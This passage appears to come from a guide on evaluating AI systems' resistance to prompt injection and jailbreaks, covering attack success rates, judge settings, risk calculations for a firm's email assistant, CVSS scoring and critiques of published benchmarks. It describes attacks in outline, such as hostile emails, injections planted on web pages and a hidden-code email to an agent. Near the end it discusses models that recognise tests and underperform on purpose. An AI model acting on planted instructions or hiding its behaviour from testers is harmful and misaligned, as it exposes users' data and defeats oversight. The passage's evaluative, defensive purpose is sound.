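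Their second condition fails if the test requests don't represent real harm. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the set's ten requests on political activity to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The condition can also fail if the judge's error rates differ between the systems.

A single model's attack success rate can differ greatly for such reasons. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% in the public competition described earlier and 4.7% for one strong attack in Gray Swan's benchmark. According to Gray Swan, the competition pooled attempts by hundreds of people and counted only concealed attacks.

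AI companies' own reports are also hard to compare, so a buyer can't use them to rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to VentureBeat's overview, Anthropic gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gives a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connections to outside services. Google publishes no prompt-injection result for Gemini 3.x.

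### Matching the whole configuration

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, propose a practical rule. They describe each result as a configuration

$$\langle M, A, D, S, J\rangle$$

of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. Each part includes its settings, such as the attack's budget or the maximum length of a response. Two results are directly comparable only if all the parts and settings match, apart from the one under study.

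One experiment by Hong and colleagues shows how small the unmatched detail can be. ABJAttack is a jailbreak that uses a second language model, the assistant, to help write its prompts. They ran it against Qwen3-8B with four different assistants, keeping the 100 requests and the judge the same.

| Assistant that helps write the attack | Attack success rate | Assistant's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 61% | 0% |
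| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 0% |

With 100 requests, the 34-point gap between the highest and lowest rates has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the choice of assistant clearly matters. The two-point gap between the OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. An attacker who tried all four assistants would have succeeded on 88% of the requests. Two papers could both correctly report rates for "ABJAttack on Qwen3-8B" that differ by more than a factor of two.

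The judge's settings need to match as well. HarmBench's judge receives a description of the forbidden behaviour along with the response. It marked 83% to 94% of ABJAttack's outputs as harmful when Hong and colleagues gave it the attack prompt as this description, but only 3% to 18% of the same outputs when they gave it the original request.

Using the same requests in every condition also lets evaluators see how many responses changed in each direction. Ministral-8B answered 55% of the plain requests harmfully, but only 25% on average across 16 attacks that rewrote them. The attacks changed the response from safe to harmful for 9% of the requests and from harmful to safe for 39%, probably because the model often failed to understand the rewritten version.

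### Testing a difference between two systems

Matched scenarios also make a comparison more precise. Suppose assistants A and B each face the same 100 scenarios once. Attacks succeed in 20 scenarios against A and 12 against B. In ten scenarios they succeed against both assistants, in ten only against A, and in two only against B.

If the tester treats the two results as unrelated samples, the difference is 8 points with a 95% interval from −2 to 18, so B's advantage could be chance. Miller recommends taking the difference in each scenario first and then calculating the standard error of those differences:

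$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_i)}{n}}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails and 0 otherwise. Taking differences cancels out the scenarios that are easy or hard for both models, which narrows the interval to about 1 to 15 points, so B is probably safer under these attacks. If each scenario has several runs, the tester averages each model's runs before taking the difference.

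Comparing many systems also makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, and with the usual 5% threshold about two of those pairs would appear to differ even if all ten models were equally secure. *evalci* adjusts for this across every pair, including those the tester doesn't intend to report. It can also calculate in advance how many scenarios a test needs. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 10% success rate requires roughly 435 scenarios per system if the samples are unrelated. Many of the tests described so far are much smaller.

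### One score or a table

Comparing ten models under 16 attacks produces 160 success rates, so readers want a single score. A fixed score also helps a developer track versions of a product and prevents a vendor from advertising only its best result. However, the ranking can depend on the weights chosen to calculate the score.

Hong and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash under 16 attacks illustrate this. The last two rows of the table contain invented scores that combine the average rate with the rate of the most successful attack. Lower values are better.

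| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 attacks | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| Most successful attack | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| Score with 70% weight on the average | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Score with 30% weight on the average | 30.7% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.2 ranks ahead of Gemini 3 Flash when the average has more than about 56% of the weight, and behind it when the average has less. The right weights depend on how likely attackers are to know which method works best. The scores also don't include the sampling error. With about 100 requests per attack, the 5.8-point difference between the models' worst results could easily be due to chance, so the reversal illustrates how weights affect the ranking but doesn't establish which model is safer.

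The effect is larger when a score combines security with usefulness. On six hosted models, a simple output filter cut the harmful-response rate by 23.8 points but lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 points. SmoothLLM, a defence that queries the model with randomly altered copies of the prompt, cut the harmful-response rate by only 3.8 points but lowered accuracy by just 2.8. If a point of accuracy counts a tenth as much as a point of security, the filter scores 17.7 and SmoothLLM 3.5, but if they count equally, the filter scores −36.8 and SmoothLLM 1.0.

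Averaging attack success rates across settings can also produce a figure that applies to no user. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, while the success rate on the graphical interface reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The average of the two rates without safeguards is 39%, which is far from the rate faced by either a programmer using the coding environment or someone who lets the agent operate a desktop.

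If one system is better in every row of the table, it will score better under any choice of weights, so it makes sense to check for this first. Otherwise, the table should be the main result, and the tester should fix the weights for any score before seeing the data. For a decision such as whether to switch on the office assistant, separate limits often work better than a score, because a good result on one requirement can't make up for a failure on another. The firm might require that the assistant complete at least 85% of its ordinary tasks and that no attack obtain bank details in 300 independent trials, which would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 1%.

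## Estimating deployed risk from test results

Suppose a hostile email gets the price list out of the office assistant in 2% of tests. The building firm might lose the list once in ten years or once a month, depending on how many hostile emails arrive. To turn a success rate into a risk estimate, the evaluator also has to estimate how often attackers try, what other obstacles they face, whether anyone would notice in time, and how much harm a successful attack does.

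### A year of hostile email

The firm's figures are invented. If two hostile emails reach the assistant each month and each has a 2% chance of causing a theft, the firm can expect 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 thefts a year. If the office manager has to approve every message to a new address and stops three-quarters of the thefts, the expected number falls to 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. The chance of at least one theft in a year falls from about 38% to 11%.

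The firm should measure the three-quarters figure by testing the manager on messages from successful test attacks, mixed with genuine ones. The only attacks she sees are those that have already fooled the assistant, and a good pretext, such as a supplier disputing last year's prices, may fool her too.

Detection affects the cost of a theft. If the manager finds the leak in the log that evening, the firm can revise its open quotations and lose only \$5,000. If she misses it, a competitor underbids the firm and the loss is \$30,000. The expected annual loss is

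$$L=n\,p\,(1-b)\,\bigl[d\,c_1+(1-d)\,c_2\bigr]$$

where $n$ is the number of hostile emails a year, $p$ the success rate, $b$ the share of thefts that approval stops, and $d$ the share of the remaining thefts that she notices in time. The costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ apply to thefts she notices and thefts she misses. If she notices half, a theft costs \$17,500 on average, and the firm loses \$2,100 a year with the approval step or \$8,400 without it.

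A targeted attacker changes the result completely. With 50 independent tries a month at the same 2%, at least one succeeds in

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$$

of months, or 22% with the approval step. A measured rate for a whole campaign would be more reliable, and the 64% applies only while such an attacker is active. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone targets the firm for a month, the annual chance of a theft from this source is about 3% without approval.

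### The least certain number

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the approval step in place.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails a month | 2 | 0.2 to 20 | 0.012 to 1.2 |
| Success rate per email | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Share that approval stops | 75% | 95% to 50% | 0.024 to 0.24 |

The range for the success rate is roughly what 4 successes in 200 independent trials would justify. The other two ranges are guesses. Doubling the number of emails has the same effect as doubling the success rate, so attack frequency adds the most uncertainty only because the firm knows least about it. More test runs would narrow the range for the success rate but not the range for attack frequency.

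Multiplying uncertain numbers also makes the answer look more precise than it is. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The combined 90% range then runs from about one theft in 280 years to one a year. Uncertainty about attack frequency accounts for two-thirds of the variance on that scale. The firm should report this range with its estimate of 0.12 thefts a year.

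The calculation can still support a decision. With the other inputs at their original values, the approval step saves about \$630 a year at the lowest email frequency and \$63,000 at the highest. If it takes \$500 of the manager's time, it's worth having at any frequency in that range.

### Ranking deployments by priority

Many organisations can't put numbers on these inputs and want only to know which system to protect first. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose a priority score for this purpose:

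$$R=f(E,F,I,D,O)$$

The evaluator describes the deployment, rates the five factors, combines the ratings and then chooses controls. For the office assistant, the ratings might rest on the following evidence:

- Exposure ($E$) is how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. Anyone can email the assistant, so exposure is high.
- Feasibility ($F$) covers the knowledge, access and money an attacker needs, and whether the attack is repeatable. The 2% success rate belongs here, together with the low cost of sending another email.
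- Impact ($I$) includes legal and reputational harm as well as the direct loss.
- Defence maturity ($D$) depends on whether the controls are tested, auditable and able to withstand adaptive attackers. A block on outside addresses would rate higher than a sentence in the system prompt.
- Observability ($O$) is whether the firm could reconstruct an incident afterwards. A log that records the tool calls but not the email that prompted them would rate poorly.

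Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not specify the function $f$, the rating scales or the weights, and these choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose the firm rates exposure, feasibility and impact from 1 to 5, giving the office assistant 3, 3 and 3 and a payroll agent 1, 4 and 5. Adding the ratings puts the payroll agent first, by 10 to 9, but multiplying them puts the assistant first, by 27 to 20. The score is better used as a checklist, because filling it in at least requires the evaluator to consider detection and recovery.

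### Scoring the route of an attack

An attack-defence tree describes how an attacker could reach a goal and where a defence could stop them. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, apply one to a healthcare assistant that uses patient records and outside tools. They score it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. The method has six steps:

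1. Model the system and list the threats to each part.
2. Put an attacker's goal at the root of a tree. The three goals are interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access to them.
3. Split each route into preconditions, such as a stolen login, and execution, such as injecting a prompt.
4. Match each step to a similar published software flaw and copy its CVSS ratings for access, complexity, privileges and user interaction.
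5. Calculate an exploitability score for each step and combine the scores along the route. Where the attacker can choose between steps, the easiest one counts. Where all the steps are necessary, the hardest one counts.
6. Add the impact once, at the goal, then change the ratings to represent defences and recalculate.

The exploitability formula is

$$E=8.22\times AV\times AC\times PR\times UI$$

where $AV$ is the attack vector (how close the attacker must be), $AC$ the attack complexity, $PR$ the privileges required and $UI$ the user interaction required. An attack over the network with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. This is the score for prompt injection against the healthcare assistant. The impact on medical procedures adds 3.60, and CVSS rounds the total up to 7.5.

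The table shows how defences change the result. The last column follows from the same CVSS formula.

| Defences | Exploitability | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Safeguards on the prompt | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Controls on all preconditions | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Both, with human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The tree helps engineers see when a further control adds little to the score, as in the last row, and makes them trace the whole route, including ordinary break-ins that a prompt benchmark would miss. But none of the numbers come from attacking the assistant, and the assumed effects of the defences can differ greatly from measured ones. For example, the method credits the prompt step with high complexity when a developer uses delimited fields to separate instructions from data. In the adaptive tests described earlier, a similar defence, Spotlighting, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro almost no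 protection.

The scoring of human approval has the same weakness. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent approval as a change from "no user interaction" to "user interaction required", which cuts the exploitability of the prompt step from 2.22 to 1.62, or 27%. The reduction is the same whether a clinician checks every request carefully or approves everything. For the building firm, the value of the approval step depends entirely on how many thefts the manager stops.

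The method also handles attacks with several ways in poorly. It rates the execution step as high complexity if at least half of the preconditions are high complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to count a tie as high, but high complexity lowers the score, so the cautious choice would be low. In one of their simplified examples, the attacker has two easy ways in and the defender makes one of them harder. The formula then lowers the exploitability of the injection step from 2.84 to 1.62, although the attacker can still use the other way in.

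The building firm would also have to redraw the tree. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's version, all prompt injection requires a precondition such as a hijacked account, an infected computer or a malicious user. But a stranger needs only the office assistant's email address to attack it. Stronger logins wouldn't affect such an attack, so the firm would overestimate their benefit if it used the original tree.

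### Simulating who uses the system

A simulation can replace some of these ratings with observed behaviour. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HEV Generative Sandbox*, divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is the type of harm, such as misinformation or a privacy violation. Exposure is how often a setting leads to hazardous situations, and vulnerability is how readily users and the model turn those situations into harm. The procedure has four steps:

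1. A language model writes scenarios from texts in a field such as law or medicine, guided by a list of hazards.
2. Another model writes a prompt for each scenario while playing a careful user, an ordinary user, a user who makes typing errors or an adversary.
3. The model under test responds.
4. An automated auditor marks the response as harmful or harmless.

The resulting loss event frequency is an average over scenarios:

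$$\text{LEF}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[CF(s)\times PoA(p,r\mid s)\times Vuln(h\mid s,p,r)\bigr]$$

The contact frequency $CF$ is the probability of scenario $s$. The probability of action $PoA$ covers the user's prompt $p$ and the model's response $r$. $Vuln$ is 1 if the response causes hazard $h$ and 0 otherwise. Because $PoA$ includes the model's response, the formula doesn't cleanly separate the user's contribution from the model's.

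Liu and colleagues tested seven models on 5,966 questions in six fields. For ordinary users, the average loss event frequency was 28.2% in law and 9.0% for encyclopaedic questions, a ratio of 3.13, although the paper also gives it as 2.97. Across all six fields, the average frequency rose from 12.7% with careful users to 55.0% with adversaries.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumed mix of users. The paper's overall average for GPT-4, 25.4%, gives each of the four user types equal weight, as if a quarter of users were adversaries. If 1% were adversaries and the rest ordinary users, the average would be 14.8%. The scenarios are also synthetic and built around hazards, so the percentages don't show how often harm occurs in normal use. The auditor also estimates severity, but the formula reduces it to harmful or harmless.

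The loss event frequency has no unit of time, despite its name. To convert it into an annual number, an operator needs to know how much the system is used. Suppose the office assistant reads 600 emails a month, of which two are hostile. The chance that an email causes a theft is 2/600 × 2%, or about 0.0067%. Over 7,200 emails a year, this gives the same 0.48 thefts a year as before.

The three methods differ in what they take from tests and what they leave to judgement:

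| | Priority score | Attack-defence tree | HEV simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A priority for each deployment | A score for each route | Share of simulated exchanges that cause harm |
| Taken from tests | Evidence for feasibility and defence maturity | No attack results | The model's responses |
| Left to judgement | All five ratings and how to combine them | The tree, the matching flaws and the effects of defences | The hazards, scenario design and mix of users |
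| Attack frequency | Part of exposure and feasibility, without a number | Not included | Assumed |
| Detection | A separate factor | Doesn't change the score | Not included |

None of these methods replaces the annual calculation for a firm deciding whether to switch on an assistant. The tree can help the firm find barriers to include in the calculation, and the priority score can help it decide which deployments deserve the effort.

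### When two scales disagree

CVSS suits ordinary software flaws better than language models. An exploit for a coding error usually works every time under the right conditions. A prompt injection may work in 2% of attempts or 60%, and the CVSS metric for attack complexity has only two values to express the difference. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that version 3.1, which they use, also has no direct way to represent agents stuck in loops or attacks that run up a service's costs. Many of their attack routes score about 7.5, and they warn that equal scores don't mean equal operational risk.

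Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, checked such scores directly by rating 52 threats to language-model systems with both CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating, a method from a software-security non-profit. By a count of their results, the two methods gave different labels to 23 threats. Six threats were critical under OWASP and none under CVSS. One threat to confidentiality scored 3.1 out of 10 (low) under CVSS but was rated high under OWASP.

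The two methods disagree partly because OWASP includes the attacker's skill and motive, while CVSS instead includes whether a user has to do something for the attack to work. Both also require judgement, and Moia and colleagues describe their scores as interpretations rather than exact measurements. Nine of the threats scored 7.6 under CVSS. Moia and colleagues explain that such ties mostly involve jailbreaks, to which they had assigned the same impact and similar difficulty. A tester who has measured success rates of 1% and 80% for two jailbreaks would lose that information by converting them into these scores.

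### What is known about real attacks

Public data on attacks could replace some of the guesses, but so far they cover only parts of the calculation. Google searched the public web for known patterns of indirect prompt injection. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. Some pages contained instructions for an agent to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google considered that simple attack unlikely to succeed.

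Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the search used a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month and left out social media. The search didn't cover private email either, and searching for known patterns misses new ones. The results are evidence that people are planting injections on websites, but the building firm can't use them to estimate how many hostile emails to expect.

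Success rates for injections found on real pages are closer to what an operator needs. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models using such injections, and smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. Because the injections were written by people who put them on live pages, not by researchers, the results are a useful check on $p$ for unsophisticated attackers. The experiments measure how models respond after reading an injection, but not how often deployed agents encounter one or how often losses result.

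Reports about malicious components need similar care. The security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers and 26% of the flagged agent skills. Because these percentages cover only components already flagged as suspicious, they don't give the probability that an agent with a randomly chosen tool will encounter an attack.

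A single demonstration can show that an attack is possible without showing how common it is. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed hidden code to Manus, a commercial AI agent, and the agent ran it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the company has since fixed the flaw. Manus notified the account's owner only after the code had run. In the firm's calculation, such a warning belongs in $d$, the share of thefts noticed in time to limit the loss, not in $b$, the share prevented.

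### Learning from the firm's own records

The firm can improve its estimate of attack frequency by counting hostile emails in its logs. Suppose it starts by treating rates of 0.5, 2 and 8 attacks a month as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 3.5. The manager then finds three hostile emails in three months of logs. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, Bayes' rule gives a 58% probability for the lowest rate, 42% for the middle one and almost none for the highest. The average estimate falls to about 1.1 a month.

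This estimate assumes she recognises every hostile email. If she recognises only half, the same count makes two a month the most likely rate, with a probability of about 86%. The firm can measure her recognition rate by planting harmless test emails in the inbox.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities and update them together as evidence arrives. The paper applies them to criminals who use AI for phishing, not to attacks on AI systems, but the same approach would suit the office assistant. It would show the uncertainty about each input, which a single score would hide. The first estimates would still depend on expert judgement, and a network with the wrong links could give wrong estimates with too little uncertainty.

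### Whether benchmark scores predict compromises

A benchmark would be much more useful for estimating risk if systems with worse scores later suffered more compromises. None of the works in this section tests this by comparing benchmark scores with later incidents in the same deployments. Khodayari and colleagues come closest by using real injections, but they still measure a model's behaviour in an experiment.

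Such a study would need many deployments, because successful attacks on any one of them may be rare. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against assistants in one group of firms and 4% of the time in another, and both groups otherwise match the building firm. Firms in the two groups would average 0.12 and 0.24 thefts a year, respectively. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would have to follow about 200 firms in each group for a year.

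They would also need to record each firm's permissions, approval rules and number of hostile emails. Firms that attract more attacks could buy the most resistant models for that reason and still suffer more thefts, so without these records, better benchmark scores would appear to predict worse security. Undetected thefts would add another error, especially if firms with poor logs also tend to choose weaker models.

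## Checking a published security evaluation

The building firm will probably rely on published results for some tests. It might read that one model scores 97.13% on defence against prompt injection and that attackers compromise a second model 2.3% of the time. These percentages may count different things, so the firm has to find out what each one measures before using either.

### Six questions for any result

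It helps to begin with the tester's own page, because news reports often leave out the conditions. The reader can then write down the answers to six questions:

1. What did the testers attack? The answer should cover the model's version and settings, its tools and permissions, and whether its safeguards were on.
2. Who was the attacker? An outsider with a list of old attacks is a much easier opponent than an expert who knows the product.
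3. What was the budget? This means attempts, turns, money or time.
4. How did the testers judge success? The reader needs the success condition, the judge and, if possible, the judge's error rates.
5. How uncertain is the result? The number of separate scenarios matters more than the number of runs.
6. Who paid, and what do the testers sell?

If an answer is missing, the reader can ask the tester for it. If that fails, they can work out how much the result would change under each plausible answer. They don't need the missing answer if it couldn't change their decision.

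The nonprofit FAR.AI answers several of these questions in a few lines of its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in an area. Finding one cost about \$58 on Grok 4.5 and \$278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI can say only that the cost for those models exceeds \$14,200.

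The release's subtitle makes the stronger claim that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". The count of universal jailbreaks can't show that, because a jailbreak that worked on 70% of the requests in an area would not have been included.

### What the tracker's 2.3% counts

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The best result on indirect prompt injection was 2.3%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and the worst was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. News reports describe these figures in four different ways:

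- iAfrica writes that attackers compromised Argon 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks".
- UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks.
- Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, has attacks on Nemotron succeeding in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which would be 14.1 attempts.
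- Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* calls 2.3% an attack success rate and doesn't mention the 15 attacks.

The 2.3% is almost certainly the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, probably averaged over scenarios. The wording in iAfrica and UA.News fits the way Gray Swan reports similar tests. The tracker labels its chemical and biological benchmarks "Chance of a break within one attempt". An earlier Gray Swan injection test, published with Claude Opus 5, gave the probability of a successful attack after one attempt and after 15, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

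The difference matters if the building firm uses the figure in its annual calculation. With 24 hostile emails a year and no approval step, a success rate of 2.3% per email gives 0.55 thefts a year. But if all scenarios are equally vulnerable and attempts are independent, a 2.3% chance of at least one success in 15 attacks corresponds to about 0.16% per attack, or 0.04 thefts a year. By the same calculation, Nemotron's 94.3% corresponds to about 17% per attack.

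The tracker's front page also has a much lower figure for Nemotron. In a public competition in November 2026, 11.4% of attempts to break the model succeeded, counting each message from a participant as one attempt. This figure is not directly comparable with Argon's 2.3%, because both the attacks and the units differ.

The 15 attacks don't necessarily simulate a persistent attacker either. The test published with Opus 5 used 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario, and Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions. If the tracker's version works the same way, it draws 15 attacks from a fixed collection and doesn't revise them after each failure.

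Small differences at the top of the ranking mean very little. In the earlier test, Opus 5 had a compromise rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. An average of 2.0% over 28 scenarios could come from one scenario with a 56% chance of compromise and 27 with none, so changing one scenario could reorder the leading models.

The 2.0% for Opus 5 also can't be compared with Argon's 2.3%. iAfrica reports that Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon performed best on the tracker, with Anthropic's models close behind. Opus 5 would have come first if it had scored 2.0% there. Either Gray Swan changed the test or the settings, or the tracker's injection ranking leaves Opus 5 out. The tracker's current version is called Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0, so a changed test is the most likely explanation.

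### What developers report about their own models

AI developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The table compares two results for Claude Opus 5 from July 2026 with one that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol in October. The OpenAI figure comes from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

| | Opus 5, browser test | Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | GPT-6 Sol |
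|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0% or 3.7% of attacks succeed | 0.2% or 2.0% of attacks succeed | 97.13% robustness |
| Attempts allowed | Missing from press accounts | 1 or 15 | Missing from the headline figure |
| Safeguards | On for 0%, off for 3.7% | Apparently the model alone | Missing from the headline figure |
| Entry points | Web pages | Coding, tool use and graphical interfaces | Outside content that the agent processes |

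The OpenAI figure is the percentage of attacks that failed, while the others are percentages that succeeded, so readers need to subtract it from 100% before comparing them. A robustness of 97.13% means that 2.87% of attacks succeeded. GPT-6 Sol's robustness against direct injection was 99.99%, which looks similar but means that 0.01% of attacks succeeded. By these figures, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones.

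The number of attempts could matter just as much. If 2.87% is the success rate for one attempt, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is up to 35%. If OpenAI already allowed 15 attempts, the comparable figure is 2.87%. A buyer who doesn't know which applies can't tell whether GPT-6 Sol did better or worse than Opus 5.

According to The Decoder, the 0% for Opus 5 holds only with Auto Mode on. This setting scans incoming content for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. A firm that builds its own assistant on the model wouldn't automatically get either safeguard, so the 3.7% is closer to its situation.

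The 3.7% also can't be a share of the browser test's 129 scenarios, because four scenarios would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%. It must be a share of something else, such as individual attempts, or come from a different set of cases. The two figures therefore aren't a direct before-and-after comparison, though the safeguards probably still explain much of the fall to 0%.

Two tests in the same card also rank two models in opposite orders. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 5 (0.93%) than against Opus 5 (3.7%). In Gray Swan's test, they succeeded more often against Sonnet 5 (5.9% within 15 attempts) than against Opus 5 (2.0%). A buyer who wants a browser agent should give more weight to the browser test, although its result may depend on only a few successful attacks.

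Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on the safeguards that operate while the model runs and on independent external testing. To compare Argon with Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol, a reader needs to know the same three conditions: attempts, safeguards and entry points. The external results are easier to compare across models because each tester ran many companies' models on the same test.

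An attack success rate of zero needs particular care. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Auto Mode on, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product, which succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

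Both results can be correct. With 72 scenarios and no successes, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 4%, but only for attacks like the ones the firm ran. Rehberger never told the agent to do anything harmful, so a test built around hidden instructions could easily miss this attack. The commissioned result would have been more useful with a description of the attack types the firm left out.

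### FrontierBreach and attacks that already worked

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents doing office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It takes tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and adds attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. The attackers try to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate the system.

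The table gives some of its results beside the tracker's, where press reports include them.

| Model | FrontierBreach | Frontier Hazard Tracker, within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 | 2.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 | 64.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 | |

The two testers used different attacks and their percentages measure different things, but both found Gemini 4 far more resistant than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A buyer can rely on that large gap more than on either tester's exact figures. The two tests rank Carbon and Argon in opposite orders, and the margins of error are too wide to show which is safer.

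The leaderboard's note includes "k=5" without explaining it. Every published rate is a whole number of successes out of 210, which is consistent with either 42 cases run five times each or 210 cases in which the attacker had five attempts. The published margins of error are close to those expected from about 200 independent trials. If there are only 42 separate cases, the true margins could be up to 2.2 times as wide, because repeated runs of one case tend to end the same way.

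PromptArmor may also have chosen the attacks because they worked. In its overview, the company presents high success rates as an advantage and criticises other benchmarks for using attacks that fail on the latest models. This gives it a reason to keep successful attacks and discard the rest, but that isn't evidence that it did. The overview and leaderboard don't settle the question. To decide, a reader would need to know how many attacks PromptArmor generated, how many it kept, and which models it tried them on before choosing which to keep.

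The results of a security evaluation depend on how the tester selected the attacks. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attacks work on model A, 100 work on model B, and ten of these work on both. If the tester keeps only the 100 attacks that worked on A, the attack success rate is 100% for A and 10% for B, although the two are equally vulnerable. If the tester keeps every attack that worked on at least one model, 190 remain and the success rate is 53% for both. The comparison is then fair, but both models look about five times as vulnerable as they did on the full set.

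Selecting strong attacks is reasonable if the aim is to imitate an attacker who has already found them. Bazinska and colleagues openly selected strong attacks for b3. But the building firm can't use the success rate of selected attacks as the chance that an ordinary hostile email succeeds.

PromptArmor also calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker contradicts this, since it lists a 2.5% attack success rate for the same model, but PromptArmor may have written the claim before the tracker appeared.

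### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a developer trains a model on a public benchmark's cases, either deliberately or because the training data happened to include them. This can raise the model's score on those cases without improving its performance on new ones.

Failure First's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) claims that the model Qwen3-8B refused 84.7% of the prompts in AdvBench, an old public list of harmful requests, but complied with 98.3% of attacks from new families. The report concludes that published safety benchmarks are contaminated.

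The comparison doesn't establish that models refuse more AdvBench requests because they have seen them before. AdvBench consists of plain requests, while the new cases use attack techniques, and a model that had never seen AdvBench would probably also refuse more plain requests than disguised ones. The published statistics also imply a total of only about 120 responses. A proper check would compare old and new requests of similar difficulty under the same attack. Xu and colleagues came closer to this by keeping the attacks and replacing the HarmBench goals.

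Training can raise a model's score even if no test cases leak. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers AI companies a stream of attack findings that they can use in training. A model trained on attacks from Gray Swan's competitions might do better on a benchmark built from the same source than it would against other attackers. There is no evidence that this affected the tracker's ranking, but a buyer could ask whether any ranked developer had access to these findings.

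### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In Google's report on Argon, the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a section on this possibility and on deliberate underperformance. The model might hide what it can do in a test of dangerous abilities, and it might be more suspicious than in real use when the test measures resistance to attack.

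Suppose a model detects that it is being tested in half of the runs and resists every attack in them, while 6% of attacks succeed in the other half. The tester would report a 3% success rate, but a user whose work never looks like a test would face 6%. This assumes that the model resists because it detects the test. It may instead detect the test mainly in runs with the crudest attacks, which would have failed anyway.

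Testers can distinguish between these explanations by rewriting the same cases to look more like real work, with ordinary names, longer documents and plausible dates. If the same attacks then succeed more often, the original success rate was probably too low. A published evaluation should report whether the testers tried this, or at least whether they searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

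### Results that no longer apply

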